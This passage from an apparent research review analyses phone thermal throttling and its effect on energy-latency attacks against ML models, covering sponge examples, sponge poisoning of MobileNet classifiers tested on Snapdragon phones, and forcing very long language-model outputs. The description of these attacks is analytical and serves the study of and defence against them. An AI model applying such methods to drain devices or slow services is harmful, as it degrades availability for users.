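The governor then divides the power budget between the components. Each component requests an amount of power, and the governor converts the share it grants into a maximum speed. The chip applies this limit through voltage and frequency scaling, which lowers the clock speed and supply voltage together. Cutting both by 20% reduces dynamic power to 0.8³, or about half, of its original value, according to the formula given earlier.

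How often the loop repeats depends on how quickly the part can heat up. With the kernel's sample settings for a system-on-chip, the loop checks the temperature once a second, and ten times a second during throttling. A settings file for Google's Pixel 9 Pro, mirrored by the Evolution X project, has much longer intervals for a sensor elsewhere in the phone, at five minutes normally and seven seconds once it is warm.

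Lu and colleagues recorded this heating and slowing on their Jetson while it ran an eight-billion-parameter language model in a chamber at 48 °C. For 22 minutes, the clock speeds stayed normal while the chip warmed. At 98.56 °C, the system cut the graphics unit's speed by 6.7%, and a minute and a half later it cut the processor's speed by 3.5%. More cuts followed over the rest of the 150-minute run. The Jetson could get that hot because it isn't a handheld device. A phone must also keep its surface below a temperature limit, so it may slow down while its chip is still much cooler than the Jetson's.

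### What Android and iOS tell an app

An app cannot see most of this. On Android, according to the Android Open Source Project, only trusted system services can read the detailed sensor data. Ordinary apps receive one of seven status codes:

| Android status | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0, none | No throttling |
| 1, light | The phone may avoid its fastest or least efficient speeds, and the user notices nothing |
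| 2, moderate | Throttling affects the app on screen, but not greatly |
| 3, severe | The system limits its capacity; the display may stutter and the sound may break up |
| 4, critical | Every component runs at its lowest capacity |
| 5, emergency | Key components such as the modem shut down |
| 6, shutdown | The phone turns off immediately |

Even the detailed data may not give true temperatures, because manufacturers are allowed to report 72 °C for a sensor that is really at 65 °C as long as the severity level is correct. Anyone who uses readings from this interface to study attacks should check them against a thermometer.

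Android also offers a number called thermal headroom, which, despite its name, goes up as the phone gets hotter. According to Android Developers' *Thermal*, a value of 1.0 means the phone has reached severe throttling. An app can also request a forecast, such as the value 30 seconds from now under the same load. Since Android 16, apps can register to be notified when the headroom changes significantly.

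The headroom follows only sensors whose readings change slowly, such as the one for skin temperature, so a chip that heats up within seconds could slow down before the headroom changes much. Android Developers' *Thermal API* warns that some older phones still report a status code of "none" when the headroom has reached 0.85 or more, and that the status is then probably out of date.

According to the same guide, developers have to reduce the workload below the sustainable level for an overheated phone to cool. This is because, in the thermal model, a phone at 43 °C that draws 4.2 watts gives off heat as fast as it produces it, so it stays at 43 °C.

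Apple gives apps less information. Its *ProcessInfo* documentation describes a "thermal state" with only four levels: nominal, fair, serious and critical. It says that the system slows the processors as this state rises. Apple's 2019 talk *Designing for Adverse Network and Temperature Conditions* explains what iOS does at each level. At "fair", it pauses optional background work such as photo analysis. At "serious", it lowers the frame rate of FaceTime and augmented-reality apps and pauses the restoration of backups. At "critical", apps should stop using the camera. If the phone gets even hotter, for example in a parked car, it shows a temperature warning and blocks apps, partly so that the user can still make emergency calls.

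In a demonstration during the talk, the engineers ran a game at more than 30 frames per second, then used a developer tool to put the phone into the "serious" state without heating it. The frame rate fell to 17. Because the phone didn't need cooling, the slowdown came entirely from the rules that iOS applies in that state.

Apple still recommends the thermal state, which its *Power & Performance Group Lab Questions*, from June 2026, calls the primary way to detect thermal changes while an app is running. However, a "nominal" reading does not always mean that a device is cool. According to *Respond to Thermal State Changes*, an older Apple guide for Mac developers, the system also reports "nominal" when the thermal state is unknown.

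### Twenty answers in a row

Two studies from 2026 measured how much phones slow down under sustained load. Both used ordinary workloads rather than attacks.

*LLM Inference at the Edge* tested an iPhone 16 Pro and a Galaxy S24 Ultra in a room at about 22 °C. Each phone ran Qwen 2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to write the same long essay 20 times, with one-second breaks between runs. The researchers let each phone rest for ten minutes beforehand and discarded a warm-up run. The model always chose the most likely next token, which kept the essay nearly the same length every time, so changes in speed could not come from changes in the text.

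The iPhone generated 40.5 tokens per second at its fastest. It averaged 36.8 over the first two runs, 25.0 over runs 3 to 16 and 23.7 over the last four, which is 41.5% below its peak. The study reports inconsistent figures for the speed lost within three runs, roughly 40% in its summary and about 27% in its discussion. Either way, the speed had nearly settled by the fourth run.

The first two runs together took less than a minute, so the iPhone began to slow down very early. In the simple model, even 10 watts would have warmed the case by less than 3 °C in that time. The chip's own temperature is therefore a more likely cause of the early slowdown than the surface limit, but the study has no iPhone temperature readings to confirm this.

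The Galaxy slowed down less. Its speed peaked at 12.2 tokens per second in the fourth and fifth runs, when the graphics unit ran at 1,000 MHz and reached 68.5 °C. From the eighth run on, the unit's clock stayed between 720 and 770 MHz and its temperature between 63 and 65 °C. Speed over those runs averaged 10.4 tokens per second, 15% below the peak. The last run was the slowest, at 22% below the peak.

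The researchers chose settings to keep the Galaxy cool, so these numbers do not show that it handles heat better in everyday use. They turned its display off and fed it the prompt in small pieces, which made it spend about 90 seconds on the prompt in every run, while the iPhone needed half a second. In earlier tests without these settings, Android had forced the Galaxy's graphics unit down to its minimum speed. The phone drew less than 2 watts on average in most runs, according to its battery gauge, but its clock speed still fell. The study also tested only one unit of each phone, so it cannot show how much phones of the same model differ.

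### Hours of training on an iPhone

The Galaxy took about 50 minutes for its 20 runs and the iPhone about 11 minutes, so neither test was long enough to show what happens to a phone under load for hours. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) ran much longer tests in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*. They adapted a language model with three billion parameters to individual users by training it on each user's past product reviews. Five runs on a plugged-in iPhone 17 Pro took between about two and seven hours. The phone had no case, and its screen stayed on because iOS did not let the app use the graphics unit in the background.

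Every run began at about 166 tokens per second and slowed to about half that, settling between 83 and 89. Half of the loss came within the first six minutes. After 32 to 38 minutes, the speed was within 5% of its final level, and it did not recover during the run. The gradual decline fits the phone's case warming over tens of minutes. Geyko and colleagues did not measure temperatures, but they say the pattern is consistent with the chip reaching its temperature limit and the operating system lowering the clock speed to keep it there.

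The phone trained 5 to 10% faster on battery power than when it was plugged in, although it started slightly slower. This may be because charging also heats the phone, so the chip can produce less heat before the phone slows itself down. The study did not test this.

In the runs on battery power, training drew an average of 4.0 to 4.2 watts on top of the 0.26 watts the phone used when idle with its screen on. This is close to the worked example's sustained power of 4.2 watts. The match is partly luck, because the example's values are only illustrative, but it suggests that they are the right size for a current phone. One run emptied a full battery in 3 hours and 38 minutes, with the training barely half done.

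The researchers also compared two versions of the training software. The older version took 1.47 times as long to do the same job but drew about the same power, 4.3 watts. It therefore used more energy in total, but the phone gave off heat at almost the same rate.

### Breaks do not win back the lost speed

If a phone slows down because it is hot, regular breaks might let it cool and work faster in between. Geyko and colleagues tested three such schedules on a phone that was already hot, alternating them with continuous training in blocks of 20 minutes:

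| Schedule | Work done per hour, compared with continuous training |
|---|---|
| One-second pause after every step | 91–92% |
| Three-second pause after every step | 78–79% |
| Ten minutes of training, two minutes of rest | 88–89% |

The pauses cooled the phone. With three seconds of rest after each step, a step took 3.6 seconds instead of 5.2. But each three-second rest saved only 1.6 seconds, so the phone finished fewer steps per hour. The two-minute rests sped up training, but it returned to its slow pace within minutes.

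The researchers suggest voltage and frequency scaling as the explanation. A higher clock speed needs a higher voltage, so power grows faster than speed, and a fast burst does less work per joule than slow, steady training. A phone already giving off as much heat as it can will therefore get the most done by running slowly without a break.

### The heat indicator lags behind

Geyko and colleagues also measured how quickly the phone recovers. After an hour of continuous training, when each step took 2.17 times as long as on a cold phone, they switched to running one step every two minutes. The phone regained half of the lost speed within four minutes and 95% within six, but Apple's thermal state took 26 minutes to return to "nominal".

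The two kinds of heating in the model may explain this. An idle chip cools to nearly the temperature of the case within a minute, so it can soon run one short step at full speed. The case cools much more slowly. In the example, it drops from 43 °C to about 36 °C in six minutes and takes 26 minutes in total to reach about 26 °C. The thermal state may follow the case more closely than the chip. This would also mean that a phone that passes a quick speed test after six minutes is still warm and will slow down sooner under the next long load.

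The indicator was also a poor guide to speed in the other study. Most of the iPhone 16 Pro's slowdown had happened by the fourth run, but the phone did not enter the state the researchers call "Hot" until the 17th. Its speed then fell by only another 5%. An app that checked only for this highest state would have detected the slowdown about eight minutes late.

The lag also makes it harder to design a fair experiment. Geyko and colleagues left at least an hour between runs that could affect each other. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* describes a 200-second break between tests on a Galaxy S25 Ultra, meant to return the processor to its baseline temperature. In the simple model, the chip has plenty of time to cool in 200 seconds, but the case loses only a fifth of its extra heat. This may not matter much for that study, because each answer was at most 100 tokens long. In a comparison between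 a normal model and one under attack, however, leftover heat could make whichever runs second look slower.

### How long an attack would have to last

Both studies kept the phones working almost without a break, which few ordinary apps do. An attack that forces long answers could produce a similar load. Attackers have forced answers of 10,000 tokens from models on other hardware. The iPhone 16 Pro wrote 819 tokens per run, so an answer that long would keep it busy for about as long as 12 of the 20 runs. Most of the slowdown in that test came within the first three or four runs.

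Neither study tested such an attack, and an app that limits its answers to a few hundred tokens would prevent it. An attack that removes zeros from an image classifier is harder to make work. The phone may already be hot and slow if the app runs the classifier continuously, and it has time to cool between pictures if the app runs it only occasionally.

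## Why latency and energy stop tracking power once a phone is hot

The last two claims in the argument are about a phone that has already started to throttle. Premise 5 is that throttling raises the total energy of a task, and the conclusion is that latency then depends non-linearly on power. The earlier power equations show that the latency claim holds for any phone at its heat limit, but the energy claim holds only for some machines.

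### Extra activity costs power on a cool phone and time on a hot one

Suppose an answer takes W clock cycles and the chip runs at f cycles per second. The latency is

t = W / f

and power does not appear in it. While a phone is cool, its chip can run at the highest clock speed. If an attack removes zeros on a chip that idles a multiplier at each zero, more circuitry switches in every cycle, but the number of cycles stays the same. The phone draws more power, and the user waits exactly as long as before.

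At its temperature limit, a phone can only draw as much power as it can give off as heat. If each cycle now takes more energy, the chip has to run fewer cycles per second. How many fewer depends on the voltage. If the voltage falls in proportion to the clock speed, V² × f is proportional to f³, and dynamic power is

P_dynamic = a × f³

where a combines the activity factor, the capacitance and the ratio of voltage to clock speed. An attack that raises activity by 20% raises a by 20%. Since the product a × f³ has to stay the same, f falls by the cube root of 1.2, and latency rises by that factor:

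t_new / t_old = (a_new / a_old)^(1/3) = 1.2^(1/3) ≈ 1.06

Doubling the activity multiplies latency by 2^(1/3), an increase of 26%. But a chip cannot lower its voltage below the level its circuits need to work reliably. At that minimum voltage, power is only proportional to f, so a 20% rise in activity raises latency by 20%, and doubling the activity doubles latency.

The following table applies this to a phone that can sustain 4 watts of dynamic power:

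| Power the job would draw at full speed | Power it actually draws | Added latency if voltage follows the clock | Added latency if voltage is at its floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 watts | 3 watts | None | None |
| 4 watts | 4 watts | None | None |
| 4.8 watts | 4 watts | 6% | 20% |
| 6 watts | 4 watts | 14% | 50% |
| 8 watts | 4 watts | 26% | 100% |

As the power a job would draw at full speed rises to 4 watts, a hot phone draws more power and latency stays the same. Above 4 watts, the phone's power draw stops rising and latency changes instead. An observer who sees a hot phone drawing 4 watts can therefore infer almost nothing about how long an answer will take, because the delay depends on the power the job would have drawn at full speed.

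The limit also weakens the attack's effect on the battery. If we ignore static power, 20% more activity makes a cool phone use 20% more energy per answer. A hot phone draws the same 4 watts but takes 6% longer to answer, so it uses only 6% more energy. If its voltage is already at the floor, energy still rises by 20%.

The attacks described earlier would cause small delays. Sponge images raised simulated energy by at most 3%, which would add 1% to the latency of a hot phone whose voltage scales with its clock speed. The 57% energy increase reported for sponge poisoning would add 16% to latency.

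### How far the voltage really falls

The cube rule is a best case for the phone, because real chips lower their voltage by less than their clock speed. *Slow Down or Halt* (Tan and Chen), a study of energy saving on supercomputers, lists the settings of several processors. When an AMD Opteron 2218 slows from 2.4 to 1.0 GHz, a 58% cut, its voltage falls only 12%, from 1.25 to 1.10 volts. An Intel Core i7-2760QM cuts its clock speed by two thirds and its voltage by 28%.

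A more general formula replaces the 3 with an exponent n:

P = a × f^n

The Intel figures correspond to an exponent of about 1.6 and the Opteron figures to about 1.3. Rotem, Ginosar and colleagues, in *H-EARtH*, a study of how to choose a processor's clock speed, give a typical range of 1.5 to 3. They measured about 2.4 on a standard laptop processor and about 1.5 on a low-voltage one. At the heat limit, latency grows with activity to the power of 1/n:

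| Exponent n | 20% more activity | Twice the activity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (voltage proportional to clock) | 6% | 26% |
| 2.4 (standard laptop processor) | 8% | 33% |
| 1.5 (low-voltage laptop processor) | 13% | 59% |
| 1 (voltage at its floor) | 20% | 100% |

None of these processors is a phone chip, but they suggest that 6% is too low an estimate for many real chips, and that the delay grows as throttling deepens and the voltage nears its minimum.

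Real chips also change speed in steps. The first cut that Lu and colleagues recorded on their Jetson lowered the graphics unit's clock by 6.7%, which would make a job that depended entirely on that clock take 7.2% longer. A tiny increase in power could therefore add 7% to the latency if it pushed the chip over a threshold, and otherwise add nothing. If a chip switched back and forth between two speeds, its average latency would change more smoothly with power, but the latency of single answers would still vary.

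### A job ten times longer can take 18 times as long

Attacks that make a model run more steps raise W instead of a. Ten times as many steps take ten times as long on a phone that never throttles, but on a phone that does, the extra work can also use up the time during which the phone runs fast.

Suppose a job takes 30 seconds on a cool phone, and the phone halves its speed after 60 seconds of continuous work. An attacker makes the job ten times longer, so that it would take 300 seconds at full speed. The phone completes the first 60 seconds' worth at full speed. The remaining 240 seconds' worth takes 480 seconds at half speed, so the whole job takes

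60 + 240 / 0.5 = 540 seconds

or 18 times as long as the original. The effect varies with the length of the attack and with the phone's temperature at the start:

| Work, compared with the normal job | Time on a phone that starts cool | Time on a phone that is already hot |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 2× | 60 seconds (2×) | 120 seconds (2×) |
| 5× | 240 seconds (8×) | 300 seconds (5×) |
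| 10× | 540 seconds (18×) | 600 seconds (10×) |
| 100× | 5,940 seconds (198×) | 6,000 seconds (100×) |

Throttling at most doubles the attacker's effect in this example, because the phone never drops below half speed. In general, if the phone settles at a fraction s of its full speed, throttling can multiply the slowdown by at most 1/s. Attacks of moderate length can achieve most of that gain, since a job ten times longer gets 90% of the maximum.

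The sudden drop at 60 seconds is a simplification. In Geyko and colleagues' tests, the iPhone 17 Pro fell to about half speed but took more than half an hour to settle. A gradual decline changes the numbers in the middle of the table but not the upper bound.

### The same job takes longer after other work

The right-hand column of the table also shows that an attack can slow down later, unrelated answers. If the user asks an ordinary question right after the 540-second job, the phone is still hot, and the answer takes 60 seconds instead of 30. Someone who measured only this second question would see twice the usual latency, even though the input and the number of steps were normal.

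A formula for latency therefore needs the phone's history. The clock speed depends on the temperature T, and the temperature depends on all the power the phone has recently drawn and on how warm the room is. The job ends at the time t when the cycles add up to W:

W = ∫₀ᵗ f(T(s)) ds

Two runs with the same W can end at different times because they start at different temperatures. Short breaks also affect how long a run takes. After 45 minutes of continuous training, Geyko and colleagues timed a training step using a method that left the graphics unit briefly idle between phases. The step took 1.41 times as long as on a cold phone, whereas steps without these breaks took 1.9 to 2.0 times as long.

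The effect mostly fades within minutes if the phone is idle, so an attacker who wants to slow later answers would have to keep the phone busy until shortly before the user needs it.

### On a hot phone, time is proportional to work again

Once a phone has settled at its throttled clock speed f, the time t = W / f is again proportional to the work W, so twice the tokens take twice the time. This is why Geyko and colleagues could predict the length of their training runs, which took about 0.011 seconds per token whether they lasted two hours or seven.

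Latency is thus non-linear in the amount of work only while the phone is heating up. For an app that runs a model all day, *LLM Inference at the Edge* recommends treating the settled speed, rather than the peak, as the real limit. An attack on such an app would make each answer take longer in proportion to its extra steps. Throttling would not add a further slowdown, because it already slows normal answers.

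### Energy may rise by more or less than the work

The 540-second job took 18 times as long as the normal one, but its energy depends on how far the power fell when the phone slowed down. Suppose the phone draws 8 watts at full speed, so that the normal job uses 240 joules. If power falls to 4 watts at half speed, the long job uses

60 × 8 + 480 × 4 = 2,400 joules

which is exactly ten times as much. Throttling has doubled the time and halved the power, so it has no effect on energy. If power falls to only 5 watts, the long job uses 12 times as much energy as the normal one, and premise 5 is correct. If it falls to 3 watts, the factor is 8, and throttling has saved energy.

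Shumailov and colleagues ruled out the last case in their first version. They wrote that throttled tasks run longer, "increasing total static and dynamic power costs". This is correct for the static part, which continues for as long as the task runs. But the dynamic energy of a task is

α × C × V² × f × t = α × C × V² × W

because f × t is simply the number of cycles. Time has dropped out. A slower run switches the same circuits the same number of times, and if the voltage is lower, each switch costs less. Throttling can therefore only raise the energy of a fixed task through the power that flows regardless of the clock speed.

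### The clock speed that uses the least energy

Let P₀ be this fixed power. It includes leakage in the chip and any other component that has to stay on until the task is finished, such as memory. For a chip whose voltage follows its clock, total power is P₀ + a × f³. Multiplying by the time, W / f, gives the energy:

E = W × (P₀ / f + a × f²)

The first term shrinks as the clock speeds up, because the task ends sooner and the fixed power flows for less time. The second grows, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage. At very low speeds the first term dominates, and at very high speeds the second does, so the energy has a minimum in between. To find it, take the derivative with respect to f and set it to zero:

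−P₀ / f² + 2 × a × f = 0

a × f³ = P₀ / 2

The task uses the least energy when dynamic power is half of the fixed power. Slowing the clock saves energy until dynamic power falls to that level, and slowing it further wastes energy.

The table compares two machines on a task that takes one second at full speed. Both use 8 watts of dynamic power at that speed, but one has a fixed power of 1 watt and the other has a fixed power of 10 watts.

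| Clock speed | Time | Energy with P₀ = 1 watt | Energy with P₀ = 10 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 second | 9 joules | 18 joules |
| 75% | 1.33 seconds | 5.8 joules | 17.8 joules |
| 50% | 2 seconds | 4 joules | 22 joules |
| 25% | 4 seconds | 4.5 joules | 40.5 joules |

With 1 watt of fixed power, halving the clock cuts the energy by 56%. The task uses the least energy at about 40% of full speed, and it uses more than at full speed only if the clock drops below 11%. With 10 watts of fixed power, the task uses the least energy at 86% of full speed, so very mild throttling saves a little. Below 72%, it uses more energy than at full speed, and halving the clock adds 22%.

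By this formula, a phone throttled to half speed uses more energy for the same work only if its fixed power is more than 75% of its dynamic power at full speed. For a chip with 8 watts of dynamic power, that means more than 6 watts of fixed power, which is more than a phone can usually sustain in total, so the second machine is more like a desktop computer.

### When slowing down wastes energy on a phone

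The 75% threshold assumes the cube rule, and it falls quickly if voltage doesn't drop with clock speed. With Rotem and colleagues' exponent of 2.4, halving the clock speed wastes energy if fixed power exceeds 62% of full-speed dynamic power. With an exponent of 1.5, the threshold is 29%.

Once the voltage reaches its floor, any further slowdown raises the energy used per task, because dynamic energy per task stays constant while the phone draws fixed power for longer. If a phone at this floor draws 2 watts of dynamic power and 1 watt of fixed power, a task that takes one second uses 3 joules. At half the clock speed, the phone draws 1 + 1 = 2 watts for two seconds and uses 4 joules, a third more. A phone that throttles deeply could therefore save energy with its first few cuts in clock speed and lose some of that saving with later ones.

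Heat also raises the fixed power, because leakage grows with temperature. If leakage made up all of P₀ and a hot chip leaked 30% more, the best clock speed would rise by about 9%. This makes throttling slightly less favourable than the formula gives for a cool chip, though throttling also stops the chip from getting hotter and leaking more.

The screen is harder to classify. If the user keeps it on only to wait for an answer, it belongs in P₀, because a slower answer means more screen time. If the user would be looking at the phone anyway, the screen uses the same energy at every clock speed. *EnerInfer* found that long display times after the model had finished diluted the savings from its more efficient settings. This suggests that in everyday use, much of the screen's energy doesn't depend on how fast the answer arrives.

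### Energy per answer and energy per hour

Premise 5 is about energy per task, but an attacker who wants to drain a battery may care more about energy per hour. Throttling always lowers energy per hour because it lowers power. At half speed, the machine with 10 watts of fixed power uses 22% more energy per task, but its draw falls from 18 to 11 watts, so a battery would last over 60% longer.

How throttling affects energy use depends on what ends the attack. If the model has to finish a 10,000-token answer, the amount of work is fixed, and throttling may raise or lower the total energy used. If the attack keeps the model busy until the user closes the app, the time is fixed, so throttling reduces battery drain, but the user gets fewer answers.

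### Waiting for memory

Both formulas assume that halving the clock doubles the time. This is wrong for tasks in which the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Language models are a common example. To generate one token, the chip has to read almost all of the model's weights from memory, and the memory's speed often determines how long this takes.

Rotem and colleagues handle this by dividing the running time into a part that depends on the processor's clock and a part that doesn't. If c is the share of the time at full speed that depends on the clock, and f is now the clock speed as a fraction of its maximum, the time grows by a factor of

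c / f + 1 − c

For a task that is half memory-bound, c is 0.5, and halving the clock makes it take 1.5 times as long instead of twice as long. On the machine with 10 watts of fixed power, the energy is then

1.5 seconds × 11 watts = 16.5 joules

compared with 18 at full speed. The same throttling that wasted 22% on a purely computational task now saves 8%, while latency still rises by half. So one phone could waste energy when it throttles during image classification and save energy when it throttles during text generation.

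This only works if the memory keeps its speed. Android phones can slow the memory bus as well when they get hot, which would lengthen the part of the task limited by memory speed. *EnerInfer* adjusts the clocks of both the neural accelerator and the memory because both affect speed, power and heat.

Software estimates of energy are least reliable when a phone is hot. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* warns that they can drift from the true values during long language-model sessions, because throttling makes clock speeds fluctuate and simple models of static power leave out the feedback between heat and leakage.

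### The paper behind the energy claim

Shumailov and colleagues cite *Energy Aware Race to Halt* (Rotem, Ginosar and colleagues, 2014) for the claim that throttling increases overall energy consumption. "Race to halt" is a strategy for saving energy in which the processor runs at top speed so that the whole computer can switch off sooner. If this were always the best strategy, slowing down would always waste energy, as premise 5 requires.

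The 2014 paper describes an algorithm that looks for the clock speed with the lowest total energy. *H-EARtH*, the follow-up, distinguishes three cases. The best speed is the lowest when the processor uses most of the power, the highest when the rest of the computer does, and somewhere in between when the two are balanced. This matches the formula with P₀, which depends mostly on the rest of the computer.

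The follow-up also reprints the 2014 measurements, in which the researchers ran 37 benchmark programs on two Intel laptop processors. The table shows how much energy the algorithm saved compared with always using the highest or the lowest clock speed:

| Energy saved | Standard processor | Low-voltage processor |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the highest speed, on average | 15.9% | 1.6% |
| Compared with the highest speed, at most | 33.1% | 15.2% |
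| Compared with the lowest speed, on average | 4.8% | 18.4% |
| Compared with the lowest speed, at most | 17.0% | 43.6% |

On the standard processor, the lowest speed was usually closer to the optimum than the highest speed, so slowing down tended to save energy. On the low-voltage processor, the highest speed was usually closer, and the lowest used up to 77% more energy than the best one. This difference fits the exponents of 2.4 and 1.5. The low-voltage processor's power falls less when it slows down, so the drop in power makes up for less of the longer running time.

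The published version of *H-EARtH* (Rotem, Weiser and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of premise 5 on a newer mobile processor, comparing its algorithm with the speed control built into Windows 10. In a test of a note-taking web app, Windows ran the processor at 0.91 GHz on average and the algorithm ran it at 1.11 GHz. The faster setting scored 20% higher and used 13% less energy. In two of the other tests, however, the algorithm used 2 to 4% more energy.

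In the laptop measurements, the researchers chose the clock speeds themselves, from a list of eight, to see how energy depended on them; they were not studying overheating. The results apply to throttling because a chip uses the same mechanism to slow down in both cases, but a thermal governor sets the speed to limit temperature, regardless of which speed uses the least energy. The paper therefore supports the claim that throttling can raise total energy, but not the unqualified wording in *Sponge Examples*, because on one processor in the paper, slowing down usually lowered total energy.

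### The graphics processor that used more energy when throttled

Shumailov and colleagues also report in a footnote that their desktop graphics processor used more energy when it throttled. They give no figures for clock speed, time or energy, so the size of the effect is unknown.

By the formula, halving the processor's clock at its 250-watt limit would raise the energy per task only if at least 107 watts were fixed power, assuming the cube rule. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 3, 57 watts would be enough. A large graphics card with its own memory and a hot, leaky chip could plausibly have 57 watts of fixed power. A mild slowdown with almost no change in voltage would raise the energy per task with even less fixed power.

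The paper's main results cannot confirm the footnote. In all 13 comparisons between natural and sponge text, energy rose by a larger factor than time, which means average power was higher under attack. Throttling lowers power, so something else must have affected these measurements more. Sponge inputs probably kept more of the processor busy than short natural sentences did.

The footnote seems to contradict a remark in an appendix that the graphics processor "consumes more energy but requires less time" when it speeds up. Both can be true of energy per task if the processor uses the least energy at a moderate speed, and more when it runs very fast or when heat forces it to run very slowly. The researchers may instead have meant power in the appendix, since they discuss the remark alongside a plot of power and latency.

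That plot is the closest the paper comes to showing how latency depends on power. The remark implies that times were shorter when power was higher, because changes in the processor's own speed caused both. But when an attacker makes a hot device demand more power, latency increases. Both patterns can occur on the same chip, which is another reason not to treat latency as a function of power alone.

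### Where phones lie on the curve

Several measurements confirm that mobile chips use the least energy per unit of work at a speed between their lowest and highest. De Vogeleer, Memmi and colleagues (2014), in *The Energy/Frequency Convexity Rule*, ran a small compute-intensive program on a smartphone for a week and recorded its power at different clock speeds. The energy per unit of work had a clear minimum between 0.2 and 1.6 GHz. *Building the Case for Temperature Awareness in Energy Consumption Models* (2018), which identifies that phone as a Samsung Galaxy S2, also found a minimum for each of three programs on a Texas Instruments chip. The best speed differed between programs, and the researchers' calculated energy curves did not fit their measurements, so simple formulas may give only rough estimates.

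These processor cores are old, and neither study covered neural networks. Two newer studies give indirect evidence about phones that run or train language models.

*EnerInfer* had a phone generate text continuously, starting with its shell at 37 °C, until it reached a temperature threshold. At the default maximum clock speeds, the phone generated 690 tokens in 40 seconds. At a more efficient setting, it generated 1,784 tokens in 165 seconds, which is 2.6 times as much text at a 37% lower speed. Part of the gain came because the shell had about two more minutes to lose heat, so the energy per token did not necessarily fall by the same factor. But such a large gain would be unlikely if the setting wasted energy on every token.

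The pauses in Geyko and colleagues' experiment allow a rougher estimate. Without pauses, each step took 5.2 seconds. With three-second pauses, each step took 3.6 seconds, or 6.6 including the pause. If the phone gave off heat at the same average rate in both cases, as a phone held at its temperature limit would, then each step used about 27% more energy at the faster clock speed. Idling accounts for little of this difference, because the phone draws only about a quarter of a watt when idle. This estimate suggests that the iPhone saved energy by throttling.

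A direct test would measure power before and after the slowdown, but the study did not do this, partly because the battery gauge moves in steps of 5%. The iPhone slowed by half and drew an average of 4.0 to 4.2 watts above idle over its long runs. Throttling therefore saved energy per step if the cold phone drew more than about 8 watts above idle, which is possible for a recent phone at full load.

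The same test applies to the Snapdragon phone that Wang and colleagues expected to throttle. Its power fell from about 9.3 to 6.3 watts, so each round would have to take at least 48% longer for the slowdown to have increased the energy used per round.

Premise 5 is therefore true only under certain conditions. Throttling raises the energy of a fixed task if it slows the chip well below its most efficient speed. This is most likely when much of the device's power is fixed, the voltage can hardly fall any further, and the task rarely waits for memory. A large desktop graphics card can meet these conditions. The evidence from phones suggests that throttling saves energy, at least until it becomes severe.

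## What attacks on real phones have shown

Researchers have run very few energy-latency attacks on actual phones. The most detailed test is by Wang and colleagues, who presented it at a workshop on secure deep learning in July 2023. Their battery readings suggest that poisoned models drain a modern phone faster, but the currents and voltages they logged during the same runs show almost no change in energy.

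### Poisoned classifiers on two phones

Wang and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories, using 50,000 for training and the rest for testing. They applied sponge poisoning, which trains a model to produce fewer zeros, to a quarter of the training data. They set the attack's strength, λ, to 1, 10 and 20 for MobileNetV3 and to 10 for MobileNetV2.

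The researchers chose these settings with a chip simulator on a PC. In the simulator, the poisoned MobileNetV2 used about 94% of the energy it would need on a chip without zero-skipping, so zero-skipping saved only about 6% and the attack could not have removed much more.

The newer of the two phones had a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 chip and a battery of 4,600 milliampere-hours. The older one had a Snapdragon 845, from the first generation of Qualcomm chips with hardware acceleration for neural networks. An app classified the test pictures over and over without a break. The researchers call one pass through the 10,000 pictures an epoch, and they ran 100 epochs per test on the newer phone, which took 30 to 40 minutes. (The paper also gives the total as 100,000 pictures, but 100 such epochs make a million.)

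To exclude other drains on the battery, the researchers put the phones in flight mode, closed all other programs and set the screen to its lowest brightness. They charged the battery to 100% before every run. They could not stop the newer phone from throttling, so they logged the first ten epochs separately and used the later ones as their main data.

### The battery readings

| Model | Battery used, Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 | Battery used, Snapdragon 845 |
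|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, clean | 16% | 16% |
| MobileNetV3, λ = 1 | 17% | 18% |
| MobileNetV3, λ = 10 | 20% | 19% |
| MobileNetV3, λ = 20 | 21% | 18% |
| MobileNetV2, clean | 16% | 14% |
| MobileNetV2, λ = 10 | 20% | 16% |

On the newer phone, battery use rose with the strength of the attack, by up to five percentage points. For MobileNetV2 it rose from 16% to 20%, a 25% increase, although the paper's text gives the increase as 20%. The older phone also used two or three points more battery under attack, but its other readings barely changed, and Wang and colleagues say they cannot draw a firm conclusion about it.

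They attribute the difference to chip design. A modern accelerator saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and an attack can take away that saving, while an older chip does most of those multiplications anyway. They call it counter-intuitive that phones with more advanced accelerators may be more vulnerable.

This explanation is plausible, but the two phones differ in much more than their accelerators. And the evidence that phone chips skip zeros comes from a Samsung chip, not a Snapdragon. A direct test would be to run the same models on one phone with the accelerator on and then off.

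Even at face value, the results suggest only modest harm to a user. The newer phone discharged at a median rate of 36% per hour with the clean MobileNetV3 and 45% per hour with the strongest attack. At those rates, a full battery would last about 2 hours 47 minutes without the attack and 2 hours 13 minutes with it. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues write that energy-latency attacks can "effectively drain" a victim's phone, but this phone would have run out within three hours without any attack.

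### The logged power and time

The test app also read the battery's current and voltage once for every 100 pictures. Wang and colleagues publish the averages and the time each phase took, but not the energy used. The energy figures below are calculated from their tables by multiplying power by time, and cover the later epochs on the newer phone.

| Model | Average power | Time | Energy | Change from clean |
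|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, clean | 6.3 W | 2,229 s | 14.1 kJ | |
| MobileNetV3, λ = 1 | 7.0 W | 2,027 s | 14.1 kJ | +0.3% |
| MobileNetV3, λ = 10 | 7.0 W | 1,933 s | 13.5 kJ | −4.3% |
| MobileNetV3, λ = 20 | 7.1 W | 2,033 s | 14.4 kJ | +2.1% |
| MobileNetV2, clean | 7.0 W | 1,620 s | 11.3 kJ | |
| MobileNetV2, λ = 10 | 6.9 W | 1,626 s | 11.2 kJ | −1.0% |

With the poisoned MobileNetV3, the phone drew 10 to 12% more power but finished 9 to 13% sooner, so its calculated energy use (power multiplied by time) changed little. On the older phone, calculated energy use changed by less than 1% in every case.

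The paper labels its power column in milliwatts, but the numbers are in microwatts, since a phone cannot draw six kilowatts. For one run, with λ = 10 in the first ten epochs, the column gives 8.3 watts, but the current and voltage listed beside it multiply to 9.3 watts. The later epochs, which the table above relies on, have no such mismatch.

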